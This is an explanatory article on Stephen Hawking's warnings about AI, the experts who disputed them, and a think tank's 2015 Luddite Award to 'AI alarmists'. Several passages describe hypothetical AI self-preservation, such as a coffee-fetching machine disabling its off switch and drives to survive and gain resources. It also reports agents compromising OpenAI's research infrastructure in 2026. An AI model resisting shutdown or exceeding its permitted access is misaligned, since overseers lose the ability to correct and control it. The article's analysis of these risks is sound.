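# Criticism of Stephen Hawking's AI warnings and the 2015 Luddite Award

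## What Hawking said about artificial intelligence

The British physicist Stephen Hawking repeatedly warned in the last four years of his life that artificial intelligence (AI) could end the human race. Some scientists took the warning seriously, while others called it overblown, outside his field or borrowed from films such as *The Terminator*. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that argues for policies favouring technological innovation, gave its 2015 Luddite Award, a mock prize for holding back technology, to "alarmists" about AI. It named Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk among them.

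Much of the criticism was a response to one sentence Hawking said to the BBC in December 2014. He had already signed a longer and more careful version of the warning that spring.

### The article of spring 2014

Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) published the longer version twice. It was on the Huffington Post website by 22 April, when the blogger Eugene Wei reproduced its ending in *We should take Skynet seriously*. The Independent published a lightly edited version in Britain on 1 May as *Stephen Hawking*, his name followed in the headline by a question about whether people were taking AI seriously enough.

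Hawking wrote the piece with three other scientists, though the headline made it look like his alone. He was then director of research in Cambridge's department of applied mathematics and theoretical physics. Stuart Russell, the only computer scientist of the four, was a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and had co-written the leading AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek were physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Wilczek had won a Nobel Prize in 2004 for work on the strong nuclear force.

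The film *Transcendence*, which had just opened, prompted their article. In the film, Johnny Depp plays an AI professor who is shot by an anti-AI terrorist. Before he dies, his associates load his brain into a quantum computer, and the resulting entity threatens to take over the world. In the interview *Stuart J. Russell*, Russell told the writer Martin Ford that National Public Radio had called to ask him about the film before he had seen it. He watched it during a stopover in Boston and shrank into his seat when Depp's character turned out to work in what looked like Russell's own department. He said the article was "at least superficially, a review of the movie", but its real message was that people could cede control over their future to machines.

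Who drafted the article is less clear. Russell said only that "we wrote an article". In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) described it as the first project to come out of brainstorming meetings at his house for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he was then setting up. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) guessed at the time that Tegmark had initiated and drafted the article, because an earlier text of Tegmark's was similar in content and style. Tegmark's account is consistent with that guess but does not confirm it. Neither Tegmark nor Russell described Hawking as the drafter.

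The four authors began by warning that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". They wrote that self-driving cars, Siri and the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* would probably pale against what the coming decades would bring. They discussed the benefits before the dangers, and wrote that ending war, disease and poverty would be high on anyone's list.

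Hawking and his co-authors then discussed the dangers in the order they might arise. Armed forces were already considering weapons that choose and attack their own targets, and Hawking signed a separate open letter on that subject in July 2015. Somewhat later, AI might bring great wealth and great economic dislocation. Further off, machines might repeatedly improve their own design until they could outwit financial markets, out-invent human researchers, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. They wrote that the short-term effect of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term effect on "whether it can be controlled at all".

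Hawking and his co-authors asked for research and did not propose to halt or slow the development of AI. They wrote that if an alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, nobody would reply "call us when you get here" and leave the lights on, yet people were treating AI in much that way. They named four non-profit institutes and said that little serious work was going on elsewhere.

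Russell had made the same complaint two months before. According to *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), notes taken by the charity evaluator GiveWell, he attributed the neglect partly to the lack of a technical framework for studying the risks and partly to colleagues who saw talk of risk as a technophobic attack on their field. He also expected powerful AI to be positive on balance, though with a very wide range of possible outcomes.

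The authors had ties to the research they were recommending. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark all sat on the advisory board of one of the four institutes, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, as Moss (2014) pointed out in a notice for the university's philosophers. CSER announced the article as the work of its own advisers. Another of the four was Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, whose founders celebrated its incorporation only on 23 May, a month after the article first came out. The Independent did not mention these ties beside the authors' names. The ties do not affect the strength of the argument, but a newspaper reader could not have known about them.

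### The BBC interview of December 2014

Hawking had the motor neurone disease ALS and spoke through a computer. By late 2014 he was using a new system from Intel. It included software from the British firm Swiftkey, a modest and helpful piece of machine learning that picked up his habits of thought and suggested the word he might want next. The BBC's interviewer explained in *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?* that he asked Hawking about AI because of Swiftkey's part in the upgrade.

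News outlets around the world reported Hawking's reply. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, published on 2 December, quotes him as saying, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." By "full" he meant AI that matches or exceeds people across the whole range of mental tasks. He expected such a machine to "take off on its own" and to keep improving its own design, faster and faster. He concluded, "Humans, who are limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete, and would be superseded."

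A report for the news agency AFP, Ingham and Mollard (2014), in *Artificial intelligence*, gives a fuller wording. In it, Hawking first says that existing primitive forms of AI "have proved very useful", then begins the famous sentence with "But I think". So he hedged the warning with "I think" as well as "could", and confined it to "full" AI, which did not yet exist. The BBC's headline dropped the word "full". He gave no date or probability. He welcomed the communication technology he was using and looked forward to writing much faster with it, and the BBC called him an enthusiastic early adopter of such tools.

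### The argument step by step

The reasoning behind the remark has four steps, which are easiest to follow alongside the 2014 article and Hawking's *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* (2018), a chapter of his last book.

1. Machines can come to match people at thinking. The 2014 authors argued from physics: a brain is an arrangement of particles, and no physical law prevents other arrangements from computing better. In the book Hawking argued from evolution as well. He saw no significant difference between the workings of an earthworm's brain and those of a computer, and no difference of kind between the worm's brain and a person's. Both arguments concern what is possible in principle, and neither gives a date. To the BBC he took this step for granted, since he began from "full" AI.

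2. A machine that good can redesign itself. Designing AI is mental work, so a machine better at it than its makers could produce a better version, which could produce a better one again. The mathematician Irving Good described the process in 1965. The hypothesis that it would soon leave people far behind goes by the name of an *intelligence explosion*, and its end product would be a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. Hawking wrote that such machines might exceed human intelligence by more than people exceed snails. He stated this step to the BBC, without the name.

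3. People cannot keep up. Biological evolution changes human brains very slowly, whereas the machine would be changing faster and faster. Russell supplied Ford with the reason why falling behind matters: intelligence is what gives people their control over the world, so anything with more of it has more power. Hawking stated this step to the BBC too, in the words about slow evolution.

4. What then happens to people depends on whether the machine's goals fit theirs. *Misaligned goals* are goals that an AI pursues and that differ from what people want, with no malice implied. Hawking's illustration, which he also gave to Reddit users in October 2015, was a person in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without bearing ants any ill will. Russell's was a machine with the single objective of fetching coffee. If it is intelligent enough, it will work out that it cannot fetch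 coffee once somebody has switched it off, and will disable the switch. Hawking left this step out of the BBC remark altogether.

The argument concludes that there is an *existential risk*, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This conclusion depends on the step about goals, because a species overtaken by something more intelligent may still survive, as ants do, and a superintelligence that had the same goals as people would serve them very well. In the BBC remark, Hawking went straight from "superseded" to "the end of the human race" without stating the connection.

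Many accounts of Hawking's warning drew on films. Ingham and Mollard began their report with the murderous computer HAL 9000 and the Terminator, and the BBC illustrated its follow-up with Arnold Schwarzenegger in *Terminator 2*. Even Wei, who shared the April article approvingly, put Skynet, the machine enemy in the *Terminator* films, in his title. Two years later, the BBC's *Stephen Hawking* described the warning as a vision of "a world where robots decide they don't need us any more", although Hawking had said nothing about what the machines would decide.

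The omission also left Hawking's warning open to a reasonable objection. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University, told AFP that evolution had wired the motive of survival into people and that it would be very hard to build into a machine. The coffee example is a reply to Tucker, because the machine needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off, only an errand to finish. Hawking did not give this reply in his BBC remarks or in the 2014 article, which discussed control but not goals, even though Russell had been discussing with GiveWell that February how hard it is to specify what a machine should value. Critics who responded to the short version in December 2014 therefore had not overlooked a fuller account of goals in either source.

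### From the 2016 speech to the posthumous book

On 19 October 2016, Hawking spoke at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million research centre at Cambridge. According to the transcript in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, he hoped that AI would help undo some of the damage industry had done to nature, and eradicate disease and poverty. The dangers he listed included autonomous weapons, economic disruption and "new ways for the few to oppress the many". He said that powerful AI would turn out to be "either the best, or the worst thing" in human history, and that nobody could tell yet which it would be. He recalled the 2014 call for research and said he was "very glad that someone was listening".

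Reporters disagreed about whether Hawking's view had shifted. Silicon UK's *Stephen Hawking* reported that he seemed to have "mellowed his stance", while a critic in The Conversation wrote that he had repeated his old concerns and conceded some benefits. The critic was closer, because Hawking and his co-authors had already written in 2014 that AI was potentially the best or worst thing to happen to humanity. The balance in his 2016 remarks was two and a half years old, but it sounded new to people who knew his views only from the BBC. His 2016 remarks did differ from the 2014 article in saying that AI might develop "a will of its own" in conflict with ours. This phrase comes closer to the question of AI's goals than anything in the BBC remark, but it is imprecise and easier to mistake for a prediction of a robot rebellion.

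Hawking continued to give both darker and more balanced warnings about AI. Price (2017), in *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence*, reported in November 2017 that he had told the magazine *Wired* that AI might become a new form of life and replace humans altogether. Late that year, according to Fortune (2018), he said that success in AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, "Or the worst. We just don't know."

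Hawking died in March 2018, before finishing *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, which came out that October. According to Physics World's *Stephen Hawking's final book*, the publishers filled the gaps from his archive of speeches, interviews and essays. His colleagues, family and estate helped to complete the text. The reviewer, Matin Durrani, kept wondering which sentences were new.

Much of the chapter on AI reuses earlier material. The aliens and their message come from the 2014 article, and the machine with a will of its own comes from the 2016 speech. Hawking's statement that he fears "the consequences of creating something that can match or surpass humans" repeats the BBC report's paraphrase of him, changed to the first person. The opposing view he mentions next, that people will keep command of the technology for "a decently long time", closely follows what Rollo Carpenter, creator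 of the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC for the same report. The chapter is therefore good evidence of the position Hawking held across these years, but it shows little about any new thinking in his last months.

The chapter sets out the argument more completely than the article or the BBC remark had. Hawking writes that computers will need "goals aligned with ours", and that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". He also writes that computers are likely to overtake people within the next hundred years if their speed and memory keep doubling every eighteen months. The inference is weak as it stands, because he gives no reason why faster hardware should by itself produce intelligence. The chapter is more optimistic about the economy than the 2014 article, with "great prosperity and equality" in place of "great wealth and great dislocation", but it is impossible to tell who made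 the change, given how the book was put together.

The American television station KHOU, reporting on an extract, said Hawking thought AI would benefit humanity as long as restrictions controlled how quickly it grew. He proposed no such limit in the chapter. He asked for planning and for research into AI that people can control, as he had in 2014, and he wanted to stop only the arms race in autonomous weapons.

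## Technical objections to the warnings, and the replies

Most of the researchers who answered Hawking after the BBC interview disputed the early steps of his argument. Some thought human-level AI, which Hawking called "full" AI, was too distant to worry about. Others saw no sign of a machine taking off on its own, or denied that a computer could have a mind like ours. Several thought the whole fear came from films.

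### Human-level AI is too far off

SBS's *Hawking's fears stir debate* quotes specialists interviewed by the news agency AFP in December 2014. Tony Cohn, professor of automated reasoning at Leeds University, expected full AI "not in my lifetime certainly, and I would say still many decades" ahead. His reason was that robots lacked common sense, the background knowledge people use to understand their surroundings, and so did badly in open, messy places full of noise, movement and faces. Allan Tucker of Brunel University pointed to BigDog and WildCat, four-footed robots that Boston Dynamics had built with Pentagon money. He called them incredible tools, but said a human was still directing them and neither was close to "what true AI is".

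The record of past predictions supported Cohn and Tucker. The Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong had noted that people had been predicting AI within 15 to 25 years since the field's founding conference in 1956, and that none of those predictions had come true. The predictions were all too early, but their failure also showed how unreliable anybody's date was, including Cohn's.

Rollo Carpenter, whom the BBC presented as a less gloomy voice, disagreed with Hawking about the odds but accepted that the danger was possible. He expected full AI within the next few decades, thought people would stay in charge for a good while, and was betting on a positive outcome. He said nobody could know whether a machine more intelligent than people would help them infinitely, sideline them or "conceivably" destroy them.

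Hawking discussed timing in his October 2015 Reddit answers, which Tegmark (2015) republished in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. When a recent AI graduate asked whether he was worried about current systems or the distant future, Hawking said the distant future. He wrote that researchers had no consensus on when strong AI would arrive, and that readers should distrust anyone who was certain that it would or would not happen in their lifetimes. Learning to make AI beneficial might take decades, he said, so the work should begin well before "the night before the first strong AI is switched on".

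This argument about lead time was not new. In The Conversation in December 2014, the computer scientist David Dowe recalled that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had made it in 1967. Solomonoff saw no prospect of very intelligent machines in the near future but still wanted many people to think about the dangers before they arose. The machines being far off is reassuring only if people can finish preparing before they arrive. Cohn's side could answer that nobody can do much useful safety work on a machine whose design is still unknown, which was a serious point in 2014.

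Progress since then has been fast, at least on work that a computer can score. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures it with the *time horizon*, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks and gave AI models the same tasks. A model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take these people an hour has a time horizon of one hour, which was about the level reached in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year.

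The trend in AI time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different ways of treating uncertainty in the time humans take changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Some of the early growth was therefore easier to achieve than it looked. The recent gains are above that range, where difficulty rises fairly regularly with human time.

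A bigger doubt is whether the results carry over to other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers can use those checks to train models by trial and error. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A test built largely on software tasks also provides little evidence about Cohn's own example, a robot in a cluttered room.

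Forecasts of human-level AI now differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. The survey used a demanding threshold, a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. For experts, an 80% chance of reaching the threshold before 2100, and a 50% chance of doing so by 2050 if it is reached, imply only about a 40% chance by 2050.

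The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts much earlier dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. So far, the panel has looked too cautious on questions with an early answer. Its experts expected the best 80%-success horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, and METR reported one of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. This is only weak evidence that 2050 is too late, because long software tasks are a small part of what the panel's definition requires.

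Cohn's forecast of "many decades" is still respectable, since 2050 is 36 years after he made it. But it is a much weaker reason to leave the problem alone now that the earliest informed estimates are for next year and researchers have working systems to study.

### There is no evidence for a take-off

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a Paris academic who worked on both AI and moral philosophy, objected to a different part of the warning, that technology would develop separately from humans. "There is no data to back this opinion," he told AFP. This was a fair comment on the BBC remark, because Hawking cited no measurements and argued from what is possible in principle. *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015) quoted a flatter denial from Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the machine-intelligence company Numenta: "There won't be an intelligence explosion." Hawkins was speaking of the coming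 decades and of the brain-inspired technology his own company was building.

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, was more helpful because he specified what would count as evidence. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), he argued that a runaway process would not start by accident. A system would have to run experiments on the world, since reasoning alone rarely extends knowledge. It would then have to use the results to find shortcuts through problems that would otherwise take too much computation, and design new algorithms and hardware to exploit them. Finally, it would have to give those designs the autonomy and resources to repeat the cycle. He considered only this last step dangerous. He did not rule it out, but wrote, "I know of no system that has done this."

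AI now does much of the earlier work at the companies that build it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. In one recurring test, Claude speeds up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, and a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another project, Claude agents designed their own experiments on how a weaker model might supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with the 23% that two human researchers had closed in a week. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

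AI systems are still weak at choosing what to work on. Anthropic wrote "We are not there yet" about a system designing its own successor, and reported large gaps in Claude's judgement about goals. In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under direction. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Two months later, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI figures showing that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models.

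METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure whether AI's help is making AI itself advance faster. It estimates that progress at Anthropic is about twice the historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and his co-authors translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, and it was their main reason for expecting AI in 2027 that could replace a company's human researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stressed that METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

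Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also pointed out that Anthropic had commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public, and that METR has close ties to the industry. These are reasons to be less confident in the factor of two, but they are not evidence that the true factor is one.

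Some systems do improve parts of themselves without help. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* ("Recursive Self-Improvement", 2026), a Chinese survey, describes a program called AIDE² that ran on its own for eight days and found seven improvements to the software around its model. In an experiment called Self-Rewriting, a model edited its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and improved for eight rounds in a row, gaining 6.6 percentage points on unseen mathematics problems. Smaller models either did not improve or got worse. The survey found no system that carries out the whole process, from choosing research questions to building a better successor that does the same.

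Ganascia's "no data" claim is therefore out of date about AI speeding up AI research, but it still holds for technology that develops separately from humans. People choose the research directions at OpenAI and Anthropic, and at OpenAI they also decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, so people still control the step Dietterich considers dangerous.

### Machines cannot have minds like ours

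Mark Bishop, an AI expert and member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, thought the process could never properly start. In *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, he gave three reasons why computers will never reproduce everything the human mind does.

The first is the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. The person follows the rules to give sensible answers to questions about a story. Readers outside would think that the person understood the story, but the person doesn't. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position because it too only manipulates symbols. A common reply is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rules and room.

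Bishop's own argument, which he calls Dancing with Pixies, concerns consciousness. A running program is a sequence of states, and if states can be labelled freely enough, almost any object passes through a matching sequence. If running the right program were enough to make a robot conscious, then consciousnesses would exist everywhere, including in the cup of tea Bishop was drinking. He finds that absurd and so rejects machine consciousness. Opponents usually object to the labelling, because a computer would also have responded correctly to other inputs and a cup of tea would not.

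His remaining reason comes from the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that mathematical insight is not computation. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement that the rules cannot prove. Penrose argues that a mathematician can nevertheless see that the statement is true, and so cannot be following those rules. The argument is weak because the mathematician must first know that the rules are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. If human reasoning were a set of rules, people might have no way of knowing that about their own.

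In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how closely a computer can approximate the answers to hard problems, with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was made with AI and followed in November. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had reported that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040.

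These proofs refute the practical reading of Bishop's point, that a machine without human insight will fall short in serious mathematics. They do not affect Penrose's claim about people, because Gödel's theorem allows a machine to find any proof that its rules permit, and any proof that Lean accepts is one that formal rules permit. Mathematicians may still reach their results by some process that no computer follows, but that process, if it exists, was not needed for some of the hardest problems they had set themselves.

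Hawking's warning depends even less on whether machines understand or are conscious. He feared machines that could out-invent researchers and outwit financial markets, which requires only that they perform well. Mathieu Lafourcade of the University of Montpellier told AFP that chess programs outplay people without being more intelligent than they are. His example supports Hawking, because the programs win anyway. Bishop himself conceded Hawking's main point, that even lesser machines might threaten humanity's future. He feared autonomous weapons precisely because they lack human intelligence and could escalate a dangerous situation into a catastrophe. His three arguments, if sound, rule out "full" AI in the strictest sense, but an AI needs only to be good at designing AI to design a better one.

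### It is *The Terminator* again

The most popular objection was that the warning attributed desires to machines that they do not have. Tucker, for example, doubted that anyone could easily build a survival motive into a machine. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, made the point more generally in *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014). He wrote that the popular dystopia "equates intelligence with autonomy" and assumes that a smart computer will create its own goals and have its own will. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University whom Sherman quoted, wrote that predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us are simply not realistic".

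A teacher of AI put much the same view to Hawking on Reddit. The teacher's classes kept having "The Terminator Conversation", as the teacher called it, about evil machines. The teacher thought the real danger was software with no motives that optimised a function its programmers had written, regardless of the harm. Hawking agreed. He replied that the danger lies in AI's competence rather than malice, a point that reappears in his last book, and he blamed the media for misrepresenting what people had said.

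Hawking compared a superintelligence to a builder whose dam will flood a valley with an anthill in it, and people to the ants. The ants will drown if the builder can finish the dam, the plans give no weight to ants, and the ants cannot stop the work. The builder does not have to hate ants or want to survive for this to happen. The ants would be safe if the builder were incompetent, which is why Hawking named competence as the risk. They would also be safe if the plans required the builder to move anthills first, which is what he meant by goals "aligned with ours".

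The comparison leaves out an important difference, which is that people write an AI's objectives and can test it before relying on it, while ants do not design dam builders. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research was relying on this difference when he said, in a remark that Sherman reprinted, that people would be "very proactive" in how they put AI to use and would not lose control. The example shows that an AI could cause harm without malice, but not how likely people are to make mistakes in designing it.

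Hawking answered the point about survival in reply to another reader, who asked whether an AI would have the drives that evolution gave living things. He wrote that a designed machine could in principle have any goals. But he cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro for the view that an extremely intelligent one would "probably develop a drive to survive and acquire more resources", as a step towards its other goals. Suppose the dam's operator is a machine told to generate as much electricity as possible. Staying switched on would help it do that, as with Russell's coffee machine, and so would using a second river, so both follow from the instruction alone. The reasoning is weaker for a limited job. Using another river or running past Friday would do little to help a machine told to fill one reservoir by Friday and then stop.

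Dietterich answered the worry about resources in 2015 by writing that engineers routinely limit what a new system can use during testing, and that "in practice it is easy". Limiting systems has since proved harder than he suggested. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The limits had failed, but the company could still turn the machines off. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions.

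Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also reported in 2026 that models had pursued their tasks in harmful ways during tests. As in Hawking's example of the dam, the harm was a by-product of the job. The reports do not show that the models wanted to survive or had formed ambitions of their own, and they cannot show how a machine far more capable than people would behave.

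## The 2015 Luddite Award and the argument that alarm harms innovation

The scientists who answered Hawking in 2014 mostly argued about whether he was right. ITIF thought the danger was remote, but it gave "alarmists" its mock prize because it believed their public warnings would scare people out of funding AI.

### The think tank and its award

ITIF, founded in 2006, describes itself as a nonpartisan research institute and takes money from companies, foundations and individuals. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists the donors that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX. The list gives no amounts and does not cover 2015, though one critic wrote in early 2016 that a handful of technology companies provided most of the budget. Companies that sell AI have an obvious interest in supporting a think tank that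 wants more of it. That is a good reason to check ITIF's claims about AI, but it does not make them wrong.

The first of what seem to have been only two Luddite Awards was for 2014. ITIF nominated ten candidates, including the National Rifle Association for opposing "smart" guns and journalists who wrote that robots were killing jobs. The public vote went to a group of states that had blocked Tesla, Musk's company, from selling cars directly to customers. ITIF had therefore taken Musk's side in its first award before naming him as an offender in its second.

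### The debate of June 2015

ITIF had already debated the issue with some of the people it was about to mock. On 30 June 2015 it held a panel discussion on whether superintelligent computers were a threat to humanity. *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares* (Krakovna, 2015) lists the speakers as Stuart Russell, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University, the Georgia Tech roboticist Ronald Arkin and ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson. Russell sat on the board of the Future of Life Institute, and both he and Veloso had grants from it.

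None of them wanted to stop AI research, CIO reported with some surprise. "The call to action is not, 'Stop doing AI,'" Soares said, according to FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* He complained that billions of dollars a year went into making machines more capable and very little into making them conform to people's goals. Veloso doubted that anyone would combine abilities such as language and planning in one machine, but still wanted research money for building in protections. Arkin called AI researchers "an arrogant crew" who needed outside help to judge the consequences of their work.

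Atkinson's position was closer to Russell's than the later award suggests, though they disagreed about how prominently to discuss the risk. ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* records him agreeing that work on safety precautions should already be under way. CIO reported that he also agreed with Russell that if the risk is too high, people should turn back, however important the benefit. But FedScoop reported that he accused some of the panellists of Luddism, and he warned that dwelling on "doomsday scenarios" could dry up research funds or cause a backlash that halted progress.

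### The nominations and the vote

On 21 December 2015, ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees for its second award and opened an online poll. Hawking appeared in two entries, with Musk as an example of "alarmists" touting an AI apocalypse and with the linguist Noam Chomsky as an example of advocates seeking a ban on "killer robots". Other entries included the paper industry, for opposing electronic labels, and the state of Wyoming, for effectively outlawing citizen science.

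The result came on 19 January 2016. ITIF announced that the AI alarmists had come first with 27 percent of the vote.

The poll result doesn't show what the public thought about AI, let alone whether Hawking was wrong. ITIF invited the general public to vote, so the voters were self-selected, and some had presumably come because they had read about the famous names. The announcement did not say how many people voted. They were picking the worst of ten offenders that ITIF had selected, not judging whether Hawking was an offender at all. The AI entry received more than the 10 percent that an even split would have given it, but nearly three-quarters of the voters preferred another entry.

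Several reporters conflated the AI and killer-robots nominations. ITIF had named Musk and Hawking under the AI nomination, and the killer-robots nomination did not win. Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, reported in The Independent that the two men had won for warning about AI and killer robots, and that ITIF had not directly named them as nominees. Patel, in *Tech Think Tank Gives Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking Annual 'Luddite Award'*, also listed Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak as a winner. Wozniak had signed an open letter about autonomous weapons, but ITIF's announcement of the result does not mention him.

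The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), published on 28 July, called for a ban on offensive weapons that choose and attack targets beyond meaningful human control. It said such weapons were likely within years rather than decades, and warned of an arms race that would put cheap copies in the hands of terrorists and dictators. Bolton reported that the letter also warned of a superintelligence turning on its creators, but it contains no such warning. By 15 January 2016, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers had signed it, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

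Atkinson replied that robots would spare soldiers' lives, and might spare civilians too if programmers could restrict them to attacking known enemy fighters. But the signatories shared his fear that public opposition could deprive society of AI's benefits. They wrote that AI weapons could provoke "a major public backlash against AI", and concluded that banning the weapons would protect the field.

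### Why ITIF thought the warnings did harm

In a passage Gizmodo quotes from the report on the nominees, Atkinson argued that AI will raise productivity, wages and living standards, but that talk of an apocalypse frightens the public and policymakers. This makes them less willing to support research, or willing to fund only work on how to "control, rather than enable AI". AI then advances more slowly, he argued, and society misses out on benefits. He repeated most of this argument when he announced the result.

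The argument that alarm harms innovation could hold even if Hawking was right about the danger. But if AI might kill everyone, a smaller research budget could be justified, and the money for controlling AI would be the best-spent part of it. ITIF's case therefore also depended on the danger being remote. Atkinson wrote that fully autonomous AI, if it ever came, was "more like a century than a decade" away, and that this "should not be debatable". His own panellists had debated the timing in June, with guesses ranging from 5 to 150 years.

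Atkinson also used the word "Luddite" loosely. Raw Story's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (2015) quotes ITIF's definition of a Luddite as someone who "seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies". Hawking met that definition on autonomous weapons, but that nomination lost. On AI in general, he had asked for research and proposed no slowdown. Atkinson nearly conceded the point in January, saying of Hawking and Musk, "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not." By then he was accusing them of giving "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite mood by demonising AI. He also noted the irony that hardly anybody invested as much as Musk in AI research, including research on making it safe.

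### The replies

Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, responded on 24 December, while the poll was still open. They found the label bizarre, since thousands of AI researchers had endorsed their agenda in open letters. If it fitted Musk, Bill Gates and the computing pioneers Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, they wrote, "then the word has lost its meaning". They added that they wanted AI research to continue and were trying to guarantee that it stayed beneficial. This answers ITIF's definition directly, but it is a weaker reply to Atkinson's fallback argument that people who love technology can still frighten others away from it.

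They compared themselves with the biologists and chemists who had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons. Both sciences had flourished afterwards, and President Nixon had said that the biological ban would not harm American security. The comparison is good evidence that a science can survive a ban on its weapons, but weaker evidence that a ban on autonomous weapons would hold, because the July letter had stressed that these weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no costly or rare materials.

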